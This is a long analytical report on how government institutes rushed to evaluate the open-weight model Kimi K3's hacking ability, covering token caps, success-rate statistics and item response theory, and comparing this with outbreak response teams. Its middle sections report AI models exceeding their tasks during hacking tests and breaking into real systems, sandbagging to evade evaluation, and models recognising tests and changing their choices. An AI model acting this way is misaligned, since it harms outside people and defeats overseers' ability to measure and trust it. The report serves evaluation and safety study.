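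There are other possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Moonshot may have limited each customer's use of the model, or the service may have been too slow for long tests. At launch K3 ran at maximum thinking effort, and Moonshot had not yet added lower settings. Officials may also have faced rules about what they could send to a company in Beijing.

Testing any closed model, including an American one, carries the same risk of exposure. But AISI has continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a chance to agree with them beforehand on what they may keep. An evaluator that signs up as an ordinary customer on launch day has only the standard terms of service.

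### How officials and journalists presented the result

The institutes first compared K3 with the leading American models, then with GLM-5.2, and discussed its safeguards last. AISI's one-line blog summary mentioned only the first finding, that K3 trailed the leading American closed models. This was accurate, but the other two findings were more useful to defenders, because within days anyone would be able to download a model that was better at hacking than any earlier open model and did not refuse to do it.

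Most of the press coverage followed the institutes' order. The next day, Shen reported in the South China Morning Post that K3 "trails far behind" its American rivals and presented this as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. The evidence for that challenge is mixed. The result should have reassured anyone who feared that K3 had caught up with the American frontier, but not people worried about what attackers could do with an open model, because K3 had increased what they could do.

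On a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) announced in *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика* that the "Fable 5 killer" had epically failed its hacking exam with 17 out of 32. The number is right, but it is the average step reached over ten attacks, one of which reached step 32 and took over the whole simulated network. TechInformed based its headline on that one success, so readers of the two headlines could easily have thought they were about different tests. The TechInformed article explained that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the evaluators had given K3 its initial access.

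The Decoder reported all three findings and added an explanation that the institutes had not given. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, which means training K3 on its answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of such work. The Decoder suggested this could explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits.

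The theory is plausible, but the assessment is weak evidence for it. The Decoder itself noted that K3's results fit the gap of four to seven months that AISI had already found for other open models. If distillation had made K3 especially weak at hacking, it would probably have fallen further behind than those models did. The institutes also tested the American models without their safeguards, which would have widened the gap regardless of how Moonshot trained K3.

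### After the weights came out

Once Moonshot had released the weights, evaluators could run K3 on their own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the most useful follow-up, because the company hosted the model itself and used three sets of tests that the institutes had not used. K3 did well on short technical tasks, succeeding at browser exploitation, attacks on cryptography and certificate forgery. It was also the first open-weight model to achieve a verified success on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry an attack through several stages. GLM-5.2 had never solved a CyScenarioBench challenge. K3 made some progress on FrontierCyber, which asks for open-ended research into flaws in real targets, but had no verified successes.

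Irregular also found that the strongest closed models kept a clear advantage on the hardest tests. The institutes' ranking therefore held, with the leading closed models first, then K3, then GLM-5.2. Irregular's findings are fairly good support for that ranking because it used different tasks and did not depend on Moonshot's service. They are less useful for judging the size of the gaps, because Irregular described K3's performance mostly in words and did not publish success rates comparable with the July figures.

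Irregular's account of K3's weaknesses also counts somewhat against the distillation theory. Irregular thought K3 lagged less in basic cybersecurity knowledge than in reliability over long attacks, where a model has to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result. A model that simply hadn't been taught hacking would probably have larger gaps in basic knowledge.

The official record is less detailed. CAISI marked its page as updated on 12 August but did not say what had changed. The main figures match those journalists reported in July. The page still described the release of the weights as upcoming, more than two weeks after the date Moonshot had set. Readers looking for current advice would have had to learn elsewhere that the model was already in circulation.

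AISI does not seem to have published the fuller test it had planned. Its list of blog posts includes nothing further on K3 through late October 2026, though it may have run the test and kept the results private. It was also dealing with an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. On 1 October it described changes to make its testing environment more secure, but it has not said that any of this delayed its work on K3. In any case, a stronger open-weight model had appeared by then.

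That model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked it first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's hacking index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score as 160 in October, against 171 for the two leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave no score for K3, so the index supports ranking closed models above open ones but cannot confirm that K3 led GLM-5.2.

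The index is also a less independent check than it might appear. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the group used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. ExploitBench measures the same skill, so CAISI and Epoch could both misjudge a model that is unusually good or bad at it. Mantell and Stewart warned that some models' scores rest on only a few tests, a weakness CAISI's estimate for K3 shared.

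K3 was only briefly the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about a month after the date Moonshot had set for releasing K3's. By October, Moonshot had deliberately reduced the offensive hacking ability of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

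## What can be measured in a few days, and what cannot?

In a few days, a prepared evaluator can rank a new model against older ones on tasks that a computer can grade. That is usually too little time to find out whether the safeguards would withstand attacks by an expert, how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory, or how it behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. These limits arise because human work takes time, long tests use many tokens, and a few attempts prove less than they seem to.

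### How long each kind of test takes

The times in this table apply when the evaluator has a working copy of the model and, except in the last row, when the tests already exist.

| Kind of test | Usual time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmarks | hours to a few days | setting the model up correctly |
| Agentic tasks and cyber ranges | days | long attempts, repeated several times |
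| Safeguard testing by experts | days to weeks | people searching for weaknesses |
| Uplift studies and laboratory work | weeks to months | recruiting, doing the task, grading |
| Tests of the model's own conduct | weeks to months | designing new experiments and reading the transcripts |

Question benchmarks are quick because a computer can ask a model many questions at once and mark the answers. Artificial Analysis published its first figures on Kimi K3 the day after the launch. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish a mostly automated comparison within days, and may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern. But a benchmark reveals little about how models differ if they all score near the maximum. On one 30-problem mathematics test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, all five models scored between 97% and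 100%.

In an agentic test, the model has to act, wait for the result and act again. An evaluator can run ten attempts in parallel, but within each attempt the model must finish step 19 of an attack before it starts step 20, however much hardware is available. AISI and CAISI published their results on K3 a week after its launch, and those results covered only a small set of tests.

Ranges also need a secure place to run. In a hacking test that AISI reported on 4 August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet, as was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening its control of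 internet access and starting to monitor runs live (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 during the roughly eight weeks between AISI's report and the resumption.

Experts can test safeguards quickly when the safeguards are weak. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But a search like this has a natural end only if it succeeds. A team that has found nothing after a week knows only that any general weakness would take more than a week of its own effort to find. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that expert assessments of dangerous capabilities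 take a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something needs a closer look.

Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives an idea of how long studies with people take. According to the company's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, and graders then judged their reports. In the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

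These are the graders' opinions about what people could have done without the model, which an uplift study would have to measure. If the graders are right, a comparison group would need three weeks to finish the task. Researchers could give both groups the same 16 hours and compare the quality of their work. A team with volunteers already waiting might do that in a week, plus time for grading, but researchers can't speed up a laboratory experiment in which cells have to grow. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically and applying the results to models of similar ability. For a surprise release, this probably means comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that researchers have already tested in an uplift study.

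A model's own conduct takes the longest to evaluate. Anthropic published its study of the Mythos 5 incident on 23 October, eleven weeks after AISI's report, even though the runs it examined were already over. An evaluator without existing runs to study would first have to design situations in which a model might misbehave, then run them and interpret the behaviour.

### How a usage cap stretches the schedule

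Developers usually limit how many tokens a customer can use each minute, which limits how fast a long test can run. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, can use 100 million tokens each, or a billion in total. At 2 million tokens a minute, that takes about 8 hours. At 200,000 a minute, it takes about three and a half days.

The next table applies the same two rates to other tests. The first two rows are the tests AISI ran in its July comparison of open and closed models. The other two are larger versions of those tests.

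| Test | Most tokens it can use | At 2 million a minute | At 200,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at The Last Ones | 1 billion | 8 hours | 3.5 days |
| 70 single-skill tasks, five attempts each, 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 875 million | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Forty attempts at The Last Ones | 4 billion | 33 hours | 14 days |
| 96 single-skill tasks, one attempt each, 50 million tokens per attempt | 4.8 billion | 40 hours | 17 days |

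At the lower rate, AISI's usual pair of tests would take six and a half days, which is most of a typical access window and leaves no time to repeat a failed run. Both rates are only illustrations, because the testers who complained to Axios about shared, capped connections gave no figures for their limits. Sharing a connection would slow each tester further. If four testers split 200,000 tokens a minute equally, each needs two weeks to get through its billion tokens.

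These figures are upper limits, because a run uses fewer tokens if the agent succeeds or gives up early. They also depend on how the developer counts tokens. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so most of the tokens are text the model has already read. CAISI allows for this in its own test budgets by counting output tokens in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at 2%. If a developer counted this way instead of counting every token equally, an evaluator could do far more testing within the same token limit.

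Money is less of an obstacle for tests of this size. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length range run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with an Opus model therefore cost less than $1,000. The strongest models may well cost more, but an evaluator in a hurry would probably gain more from a higher cap than from a bigger budget. If the weights are public, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, limited by how many suitable chips it can get that week.

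### What ten attempts can show

Even without a cap, evaluators rarely run enough attempts to measure a success rate precisely. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different from 10%. The exact 95% interval, which contains the rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

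The true success rate can also be surprisingly high even when a test records no successes. K3 did not gain full control of the program with any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁴¹, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 9%. So if those flaws are a fair sample of similar ones, K3 might still be able to exploit one in every eleven or twelve, which would matter to an attacker with many flaws to try.

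Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. One of the leading American models completed the range six times in ten. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06), which is just short of the conventional standard for a significant difference. Against the other leading model, which succeeded seven times, p is about 0.02. One extra success is enough to cross the significance threshold, which is a good reason not to take the threshold too seriously. The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, from three completions to six, gives p ≈ 0.37 and could easily be luck.

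More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly. Four successes in forty attempts would narrow it to between 3% and 24%, but would use four times as many tokens as ten attempts.

Evaluators can learn more from the same ten attempts by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps each one completed, instead of recording only whether the whole attack succeeded. On a yes-or-no measure, an attempt that fails at step 31 counts the same as one that fails at step 2. K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading American models 28.5. CAISI's page doesn't list the results of K3's individual attempts, but suppose each model's attempts typically differed from its average by as much as ten steps. With ten attempts for each model, the gap of 11.5 steps would still be about two and a half times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), so luck would be an unlikely explanation. Step counts can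 also distinguish between two models that never complete the attack.

The average has weaknesses too. K3's one success raised its average, and its other nine attempts must have averaged about 15 steps. The steps also differ in difficulty, so several models can get stuck at the same obstacle. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the record of steps alone isn't enough to determine whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

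Repeating a test also says nothing about tasks that the test doesn't contain. Suppose an evaluator tries J tasks K times each. If the model's true success rates on different tasks have a standard deviation of τ, and σ² is the average variance due to luck on a single attempt, the standard error (SE) of the overall score is given by

SE² = τ²/J + σ²/(JK).

More attempts at each task shrink only the second term. Of the 70 single-skill tasks in AISI's July comparison, eight were at expert level. Suppose a model solves half of such tasks on average, and its success rate has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across tasks. Five attempts at each of the eight tasks would give a standard error of about 12 points, and fifty attempts at each would reduce it only to 11. Trying 80 different tasks once each would reduce it to below 6, with 80 runs instead of 400. *Expanding the AI Evaluation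 Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a CAISI publication by Keller and colleagues, uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in a score in this way.

The Last Ones is a single network, so ten attempts at it cover only one task. AISI therefore treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its single-skill tasks when estimating how far open models trail closed ones.

### Putting models on one scale

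CAISI's solution to the shortage of time and tasks is item response theory, the method it used to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking score. The scores that CAISI publishes are easier to interpret if the formula uses points directly. If a model scores S and a task has difficulty D on the same scale, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − S)/400)).

Chess ratings use the same formula to predict the result of a game. A gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. Half of that gap means odds that differ by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 200 points lower has odds of 1 to 3.2, or a 24% chance. The same gap can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task:

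| Stronger model's chance of success | Model 200 points lower | Model 400 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

The formula also explains why a few tasks give a wide interval. A task is most informative when the model has an even chance of solving it. If nearly every strong model would pass, a pass barely changes the estimate. The amount of information in one pass-or-fail task is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even chance and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. When the difficulties are already known, the standard error of a model's score is roughly

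174 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all the tasks).

With 41 tasks that the model has an even chance of passing, this comes to 54 points, or a 95% interval of about 106 points either way. With 285 tasks, the number in CAISI's main hacking benchmark, the interval shrinks to 40 points either way. If the 41 tasks are all so hard or so easy that the model's chance of passing each is 10% or 90%, the interval grows to 177 points either way. For comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 were about 200 points apart on CAISI's general scale. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so CAISI had more information about K3 than 41 passes and failures. But CAISI had no results from other kinds of hacking, and this formula doesn't include that uncertainty.

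An evaluator can save time by choosing informative tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) picks each question based on the model's answers so far, much as some computerised school tests do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Kipnis and colleagues reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number, and that Spagliardi and colleagues found adaptive testing could recover a full ranking of models on safety benchmarks at over 80% lower cost. Such savings could reduce three days of testing under capped access to less than one. These methods work only if evaluators have already run older models on the same tasks, because otherwise nobody knows which tasks are hard.

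CAISI's version of the method makes the strong assumption that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested the assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. Within each benchmark, the sharpness of the questions varied about tenfold. In the example above, a task twice as sharp as average would cut the weaker model's chance from 24% to 9%, and a task half as sharp would raise it to 36%. The assumption may hold better for hacking tasks than for safety questions, but an estimate from a few unusually sharp or blunt tasks could mislead.

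*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that statisticians developed the standard tools for human exams, which have many pupils and few questions. AI benchmarks tend to have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities often bunch together. CAISI fitted its general scale to only 35 models. That seems adequate for placing a new model roughly among its predecessors, but much less so for deciding which of two close rivals is better.

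### Mistakes that haste makes likelier

The intervals so far account only for chance variation, not for mistakes in testing the model, which an evaluator in a hurry is more likely to make.

Weak elicitation is the most common mistake, and AISI thinks it probably lowered its scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software-engineering test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets. If a set-up lowers every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same. But it may lower the score of a surprise model from an unfamiliar developer more than the scores of models the evaluator has worked with for months.

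A few checks are quick enough for the first day. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve its own customers that way. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, in science and mathematics, to check that neither the compression nor a faulty installation had damaged the model. Matching those scores rules out a broken copy, but it doesn't show that the tools for a long hacking task work well.

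CAISI has published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. Its report dated 8 July gave 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while its K3 assessment, released on 23 July, gave 24% and didn't explain the change. The difference is nearly three standard errors, and small differences in set-up may explain it. It hardly affects the comparison with K3's 32%, but it suggests that the true uncertainty is larger than the error bars.

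Too small a token budget can also hide ability, as McFadyen and colleagues showed for hacking tasks, but it doesn't always distort comparisons between models. In its July study, AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the single-skill tests with the full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. The larger budget may have raised every model's scores, but it didn't change the estimate of how far the open models trailed. A government can therefore probably rely on a modest budget to compare a new model with last winter's, but it can't rely on one to determine whether the model can break into a particular kind of network.

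Training on public tests inflates a model's scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models translate software from one programming language to another. This doesn't prove that Z.ai trained on public tests, since any developer is likely to advertise the benchmarks on which its model does best. Either way, an evaluator that ran only the popular public tests might have overestimated the model. Public tests are tempting when time is short because they are ready to use and running them doesn't expose private questions.

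A model can also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by the end of 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. That finding is about older models, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on it for a new one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* judged that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but listed the possibility among the limitations of its analysis.

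AISI used an auditing game in December 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, so evaluators at least have methods to try. The simplest warning sign is an unexpectedly low score, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a reason to check both the set-up and the model's effort. Item response theory can also help, because it predicts which tasks a model of a given ability should pass. A model that fails easy tasks while solving hard ones deserves a closer look, but one that convincingly imitated a weaker model would not show this pattern.

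Evaluation awareness distorts tests of conduct the most. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test of honesty may behave differently in ordinary use, whereas a hacking score is still valid if the model recognises the test and tries its best. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, a judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

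cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is a fair one. A model that notices a test might become more careful, or it might take more risks because it thinks that nothing is real, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish between them. It does suggest that a clean result from a hurried test of conduct deserves little weight.

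More time doesn't necessarily settle why a model behaved well in a test. After the August incident, Anthropic and AISI both studied how different models behaved in AISI's hacking test, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. But they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Only better training would give much reason to expect the same good behaviour outside the test.

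### What automated tools can take over

AI systems can now do some of the checking that people would have to skip in a short evaluation. They are most useful for reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did. Ten range runs can produce far more text than a small team can read in a week, and that text may contain evidence that the model cheated, that a tool was broken, or that a refusal caused what looked like a failure.

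Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a quick search can cover a large number of transcripts and still miss a case. On 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had wanted to disclose the cases quickly and had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth case, in August while gathering material for METR.

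The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. No human team could have read that many. Claude found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity. But the earlier mistake came from the choice of transcripts, and no reviewer can find incidents in transcripts it isn't given. Having a model review others of its own family also carries some risk, since they may share blind spots.

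Automation also improves on fixed lists of attacks. None of CAISI's 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand them for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. The public attacks alone would not have shown this difference. CAISI ran this search on only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so the ranking might change with others.

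These tools do little about small samples or missing comparison groups, and they can't prevent a model from detecting that it is in a test. They also use tokens, and an automated search for weaknesses shares the same capped connection as everything else. The tools need testing too. AISI revised its automated cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as minimums. An evaluator can hardly do that work in the week of a surprise release, and a new model may cheat in ways the old examples don't cover.

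## What do outbreak response teams show about working at short notice?

When a dangerous infection appears, public health agencies need to find out within days what it is, how it spreads and what might stop it, usually with too few people and poor data. Their experience shows which preparations save time and which are weaker than they looked. The studies of outbreak response don't discuss AI, so applying their findings to model evaluation takes judgement.

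### The slow response to Ebola

Much of the current system is a reaction to the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people. Doctors misdiagnosed the disease for months. Even after they identified it, a coordinated response did not start immediately, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study from Thailand. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until August 2014.

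*An innovative and integrated model for global outbreak response and research* (Raftery, Hossain and Palmer, 2021) summarises the criticisms made in the later reviews. Critics said that WHO had failed to recognise how severe the outbreak could become and had not coordinated an effective early response. They accused many of the richest countries of ignoring the epidemic until it threatened them. The affected countries also had weak health systems and had prepared poorly for outbreaks. The reviews recommended improvements in all these areas, and in disease surveillance and research.

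An estimated 2,500 foreign staff eventually went to help, but most of the drug and vaccine trials started too late, when there were too few new patients to give a clear answer. One interviewee told Raftery and colleagues that responders had treated nearly 30,000 cases and that the death rate had fallen from 70 or 80% to about 50%. Nobody knew why, because the responders had not collected enough data.

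### Experts on loan

WHO already had a way to send experts to an outbreak, the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN). The network began in April 2000 with 60 institutions, according to *GOARN*, a page from WHO's staff manual. It now has more than 310, including health ministries, universities, laboratories and charities. These institutions employ the experts and lend them out when a country asks for help.

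*Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) describes how this works. The affected country and WHO first decide what expertise is missing. WHO then sends the members a request that gives the known facts, the skills needed, the urgency and the likely length of the job. A contact person at each institution looks for suitable staff and submits offers. The home institution keeps paying the expert's salary and has to arrange cover for their normal work, usually for four to six weeks.

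WHO pays for travel and living costs. The UK's outbreak team tells its staff that they will work for WHO on a one-dollar contract and must not travel until they have signed it, but that they can prepare much of the paperwork in advance (UK-PHRST, 2021).

By the end of 2024, GOARN had sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations, or about 20 people per operation, for an average of 33 days each. GOARN employs few of these experts itself, so it depends on their employers to release them at inconvenient times, and many employers are not ready to do so.

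*Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Parry, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports a July 2022 survey of the network's 85 members in Asia and the Pacific, 47 of which replied. Only 19 (40%) said they could send somebody immediately, and only 21 (45%) had ever sent anyone through the network. Nine said they brought in a replacement while their expert was away, although the network expects every member to arrange cover. Members also complained of slow internal approvals, contract problems and competing work at their own institutions. The 38 members that didn't reply may well be less active, in which case the share of all 85 that could send somebody immediately would be below 40%.

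Borrowing experts is harder in a large emergency because the lenders need their own staff. *Existing operational standards for field deployments of rapid response mobile laboratories* notes that border closures and visa delays also made this harder during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, two thirds of the members were interested in letting their experts help remotely. Remote work would avoid the need for visas, but the experts' own institutions would still need them.

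### A standing team

The UK responded to Ebola by creating the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, whose main job is to be available. The team is a partnership between the government's public health agency and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), funded by the overseas aid budget. It started with about a dozen people who could travel, including epidemiologists, microbiologists, clinical researchers, a social scientist and a logistician. They do research and training between outbreaks, so they don't leave another employer short-staffed when they deploy.

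The team can deploy only after a request from the affected country's government, WHO, GOARN or a British humanitarian mission, followed by approval from British ministers. Before approving a deployment to Ethiopia in 2017, ministers considered how sending the team might look while a British and an Ethiopian candidate were competing to lead WHO. Once ministers agree, the team has 48 hours to leave. This limit measures the team's readiness but excludes the time taken by the request and approval, which can be much longer.

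Setting up the team was slow too. The prime minister announced it in June 2015. LSHTM's *UK global health team ready to respond to disease outbreaks* (2016) described it as "fully operational" at its launch in November 2016, but Raftery and colleagues found that it first deployed in April 2017 and recruited its permanent travelling staff between June and September that year. A member of the interim team told them it had felt like a placeholder, there so that officials could tick a box.

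The team then deployed seven times in its first year of operations, five of them through GOARN, and UKHSA's *Five years of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team* (2021) counts 23 deployments in five years. The independent *End-point evaluation of the UK Public Health Rapid Support Team (UK-PHRST)* (Tu Thanh, Sherratt and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the team had experts ready to leave within 48 hours, and that GOARN and the governments the team helped reported a faster and better response. But it also found the team overstretched and at high risk of burnout. Short-term funding made it hard to hire, some staff left, and the team had trouble getting hold of its reservists. A standing team still needs enough staff of its own to avoid relying on borrowed ones.

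Preparation also affects how useful experts are once they arrive. *Impact of international public health deployments on national outbreak preparedness and response* (Nzegwu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) found that both the agencies sending experts and the governments receiving them linked a deployment's success to how well the expert had prepared. Of 142 survey respondents, 77% said that recent deployments had fully contributed to improving the emergency response system. Many respondents had been deployed themselves, so the figure is probably too high. The study recommends that countries write plans for receiving experts that cover when to ask for help, whom to contact and what the experts will need.

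### The 7-1-7 target

Governments can use the 7-1-7 target, which researchers proposed in 2021, to judge whether a whole outbreak response was fast enough, which a roster of available responders can't show. The target sets a time limit for each of three steps. Health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start and report it to the responsible authority within 1 day. The authorities then have 7 days to complete the early response.

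The early response consists of seven actions:

- sending investigators
- assessing who is at risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- starting treatment and infection control in hospitals
- starting protective measures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up a body to coordinate the work

Most of these only require the authorities to start something, so a country can meet the target and still face a long outbreak.

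Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, tested the target on 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The events, from 2018 to 2022, ranged from Lassa fever and measles to chemical poisoning. Officials searched the records for the date of each step, then met for a day to check the dates and agree on what had caused delays.

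| Step | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | Median time | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | outbreak begins | somebody first records it | 7 days | 6 days | 22 of 41 (54%) |
| Notification | first record | responsible authority learns of it | 1 day | same day | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Early response | authority learns of it | last of the seven actions | 7 days | 8 days | 20 of 41 (49%) |

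Only 11 of the 41 events (27%) met all three targets. About 8 would have done so if success at one step had been unrelated to success at the others, so doing well at one step only modestly predicted doing well at the rest. In 80% of the events, the authorities began at least one of the seven actions within a day of hearing about the outbreak, but finishing all seven took much longer. The most common cause of delay in the response was difficulty getting money and other resources.

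The results also varied by disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Lassa fever, met the full target. None of the 10 outbreaks of diseases such as measles and polio did, and their responses took a median of 31 days to complete. Perhaps the rarer and more frightening diseases get faster attention, or perhaps countries have better plans for them.

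These percentages don't show how fast the five countries usually respond. The countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, and officials often judged responses they had been responsible for. When the date of an action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. The study is stronger evidence that governments can measure each step and find where they lose time than that 27% is the normal success rate. Even so, the target has since spread widely, and WHO included it in the work programme it published in 2025.

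### Uganda in 2026

Uganda met all three targets in May 2026, when people infected with Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, arrived from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) dates the first infected traveller's arrival to 8 May. A community leader alerted a senior health official on 14 May, and the authorities completed the last of the seven actions two days later. By 8 July Uganda had confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them imported.

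The authorities could move this fast because they already had most of what they needed. Laboratories had trained staff and chemicals for identifying the virus and reading its genome, and a transport network to bring in samples. The main hospital in Kampala had an 84-bed Ebola unit. The health ministry had contracts for waste collection and protective equipment, and public information already translated into local languages. Officials adapted the response plans from earlier Ebola outbreaks, and within three hours of the laboratory's confirmation they had appointed someone to run the response.

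Eight weeks into the outbreak, 74 people from the ministry and its partners spent two days reconstructing what had happened. They divided into nine groups, one for each part of the response, and proposed a remedy for nearly every problem they found. Some problems were mundane. Laboratory workers had been slow to use the electronic reporting system because many had no user accounts, and one border post had no routine screening after 6 p.m. More seriously, health workers had not suspected Ebola because the patients lacked the classic bleeding symptoms. The first patient Uganda identified had gone to a private hospital on 11 May, three days before the alert.

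The review is limited as evidence because Ugandan officials were largely assessing their own work. The six days are also counted from when the virus entered Uganda, so they exclude the time it had already been spreading in Congo. The outbreak continued in Congo, where ECDC (2026), the EU's disease control agency, still described the situation as critical on 21 September. Ford (2026), in *UK deploys public health team to support Ebola outbreak response*, reported the deployment of British specialists to Congo on 16 June, a month after the two countries declared their outbreaks.

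### Studies that can start in days

A response team that arrives quickly still can't collect good evidence until it has designed a study and received permission to run it. One way to avoid this delay is to write the study plan, or protocol, before the outbreak. The Clinical Characterisation Protocol of ISARIC, an international group of clinical researchers, is a general plan for recording symptoms and taking samples from patients with any severe new infection. Ethics committees can approve it before anyone knows what the next disease will be.

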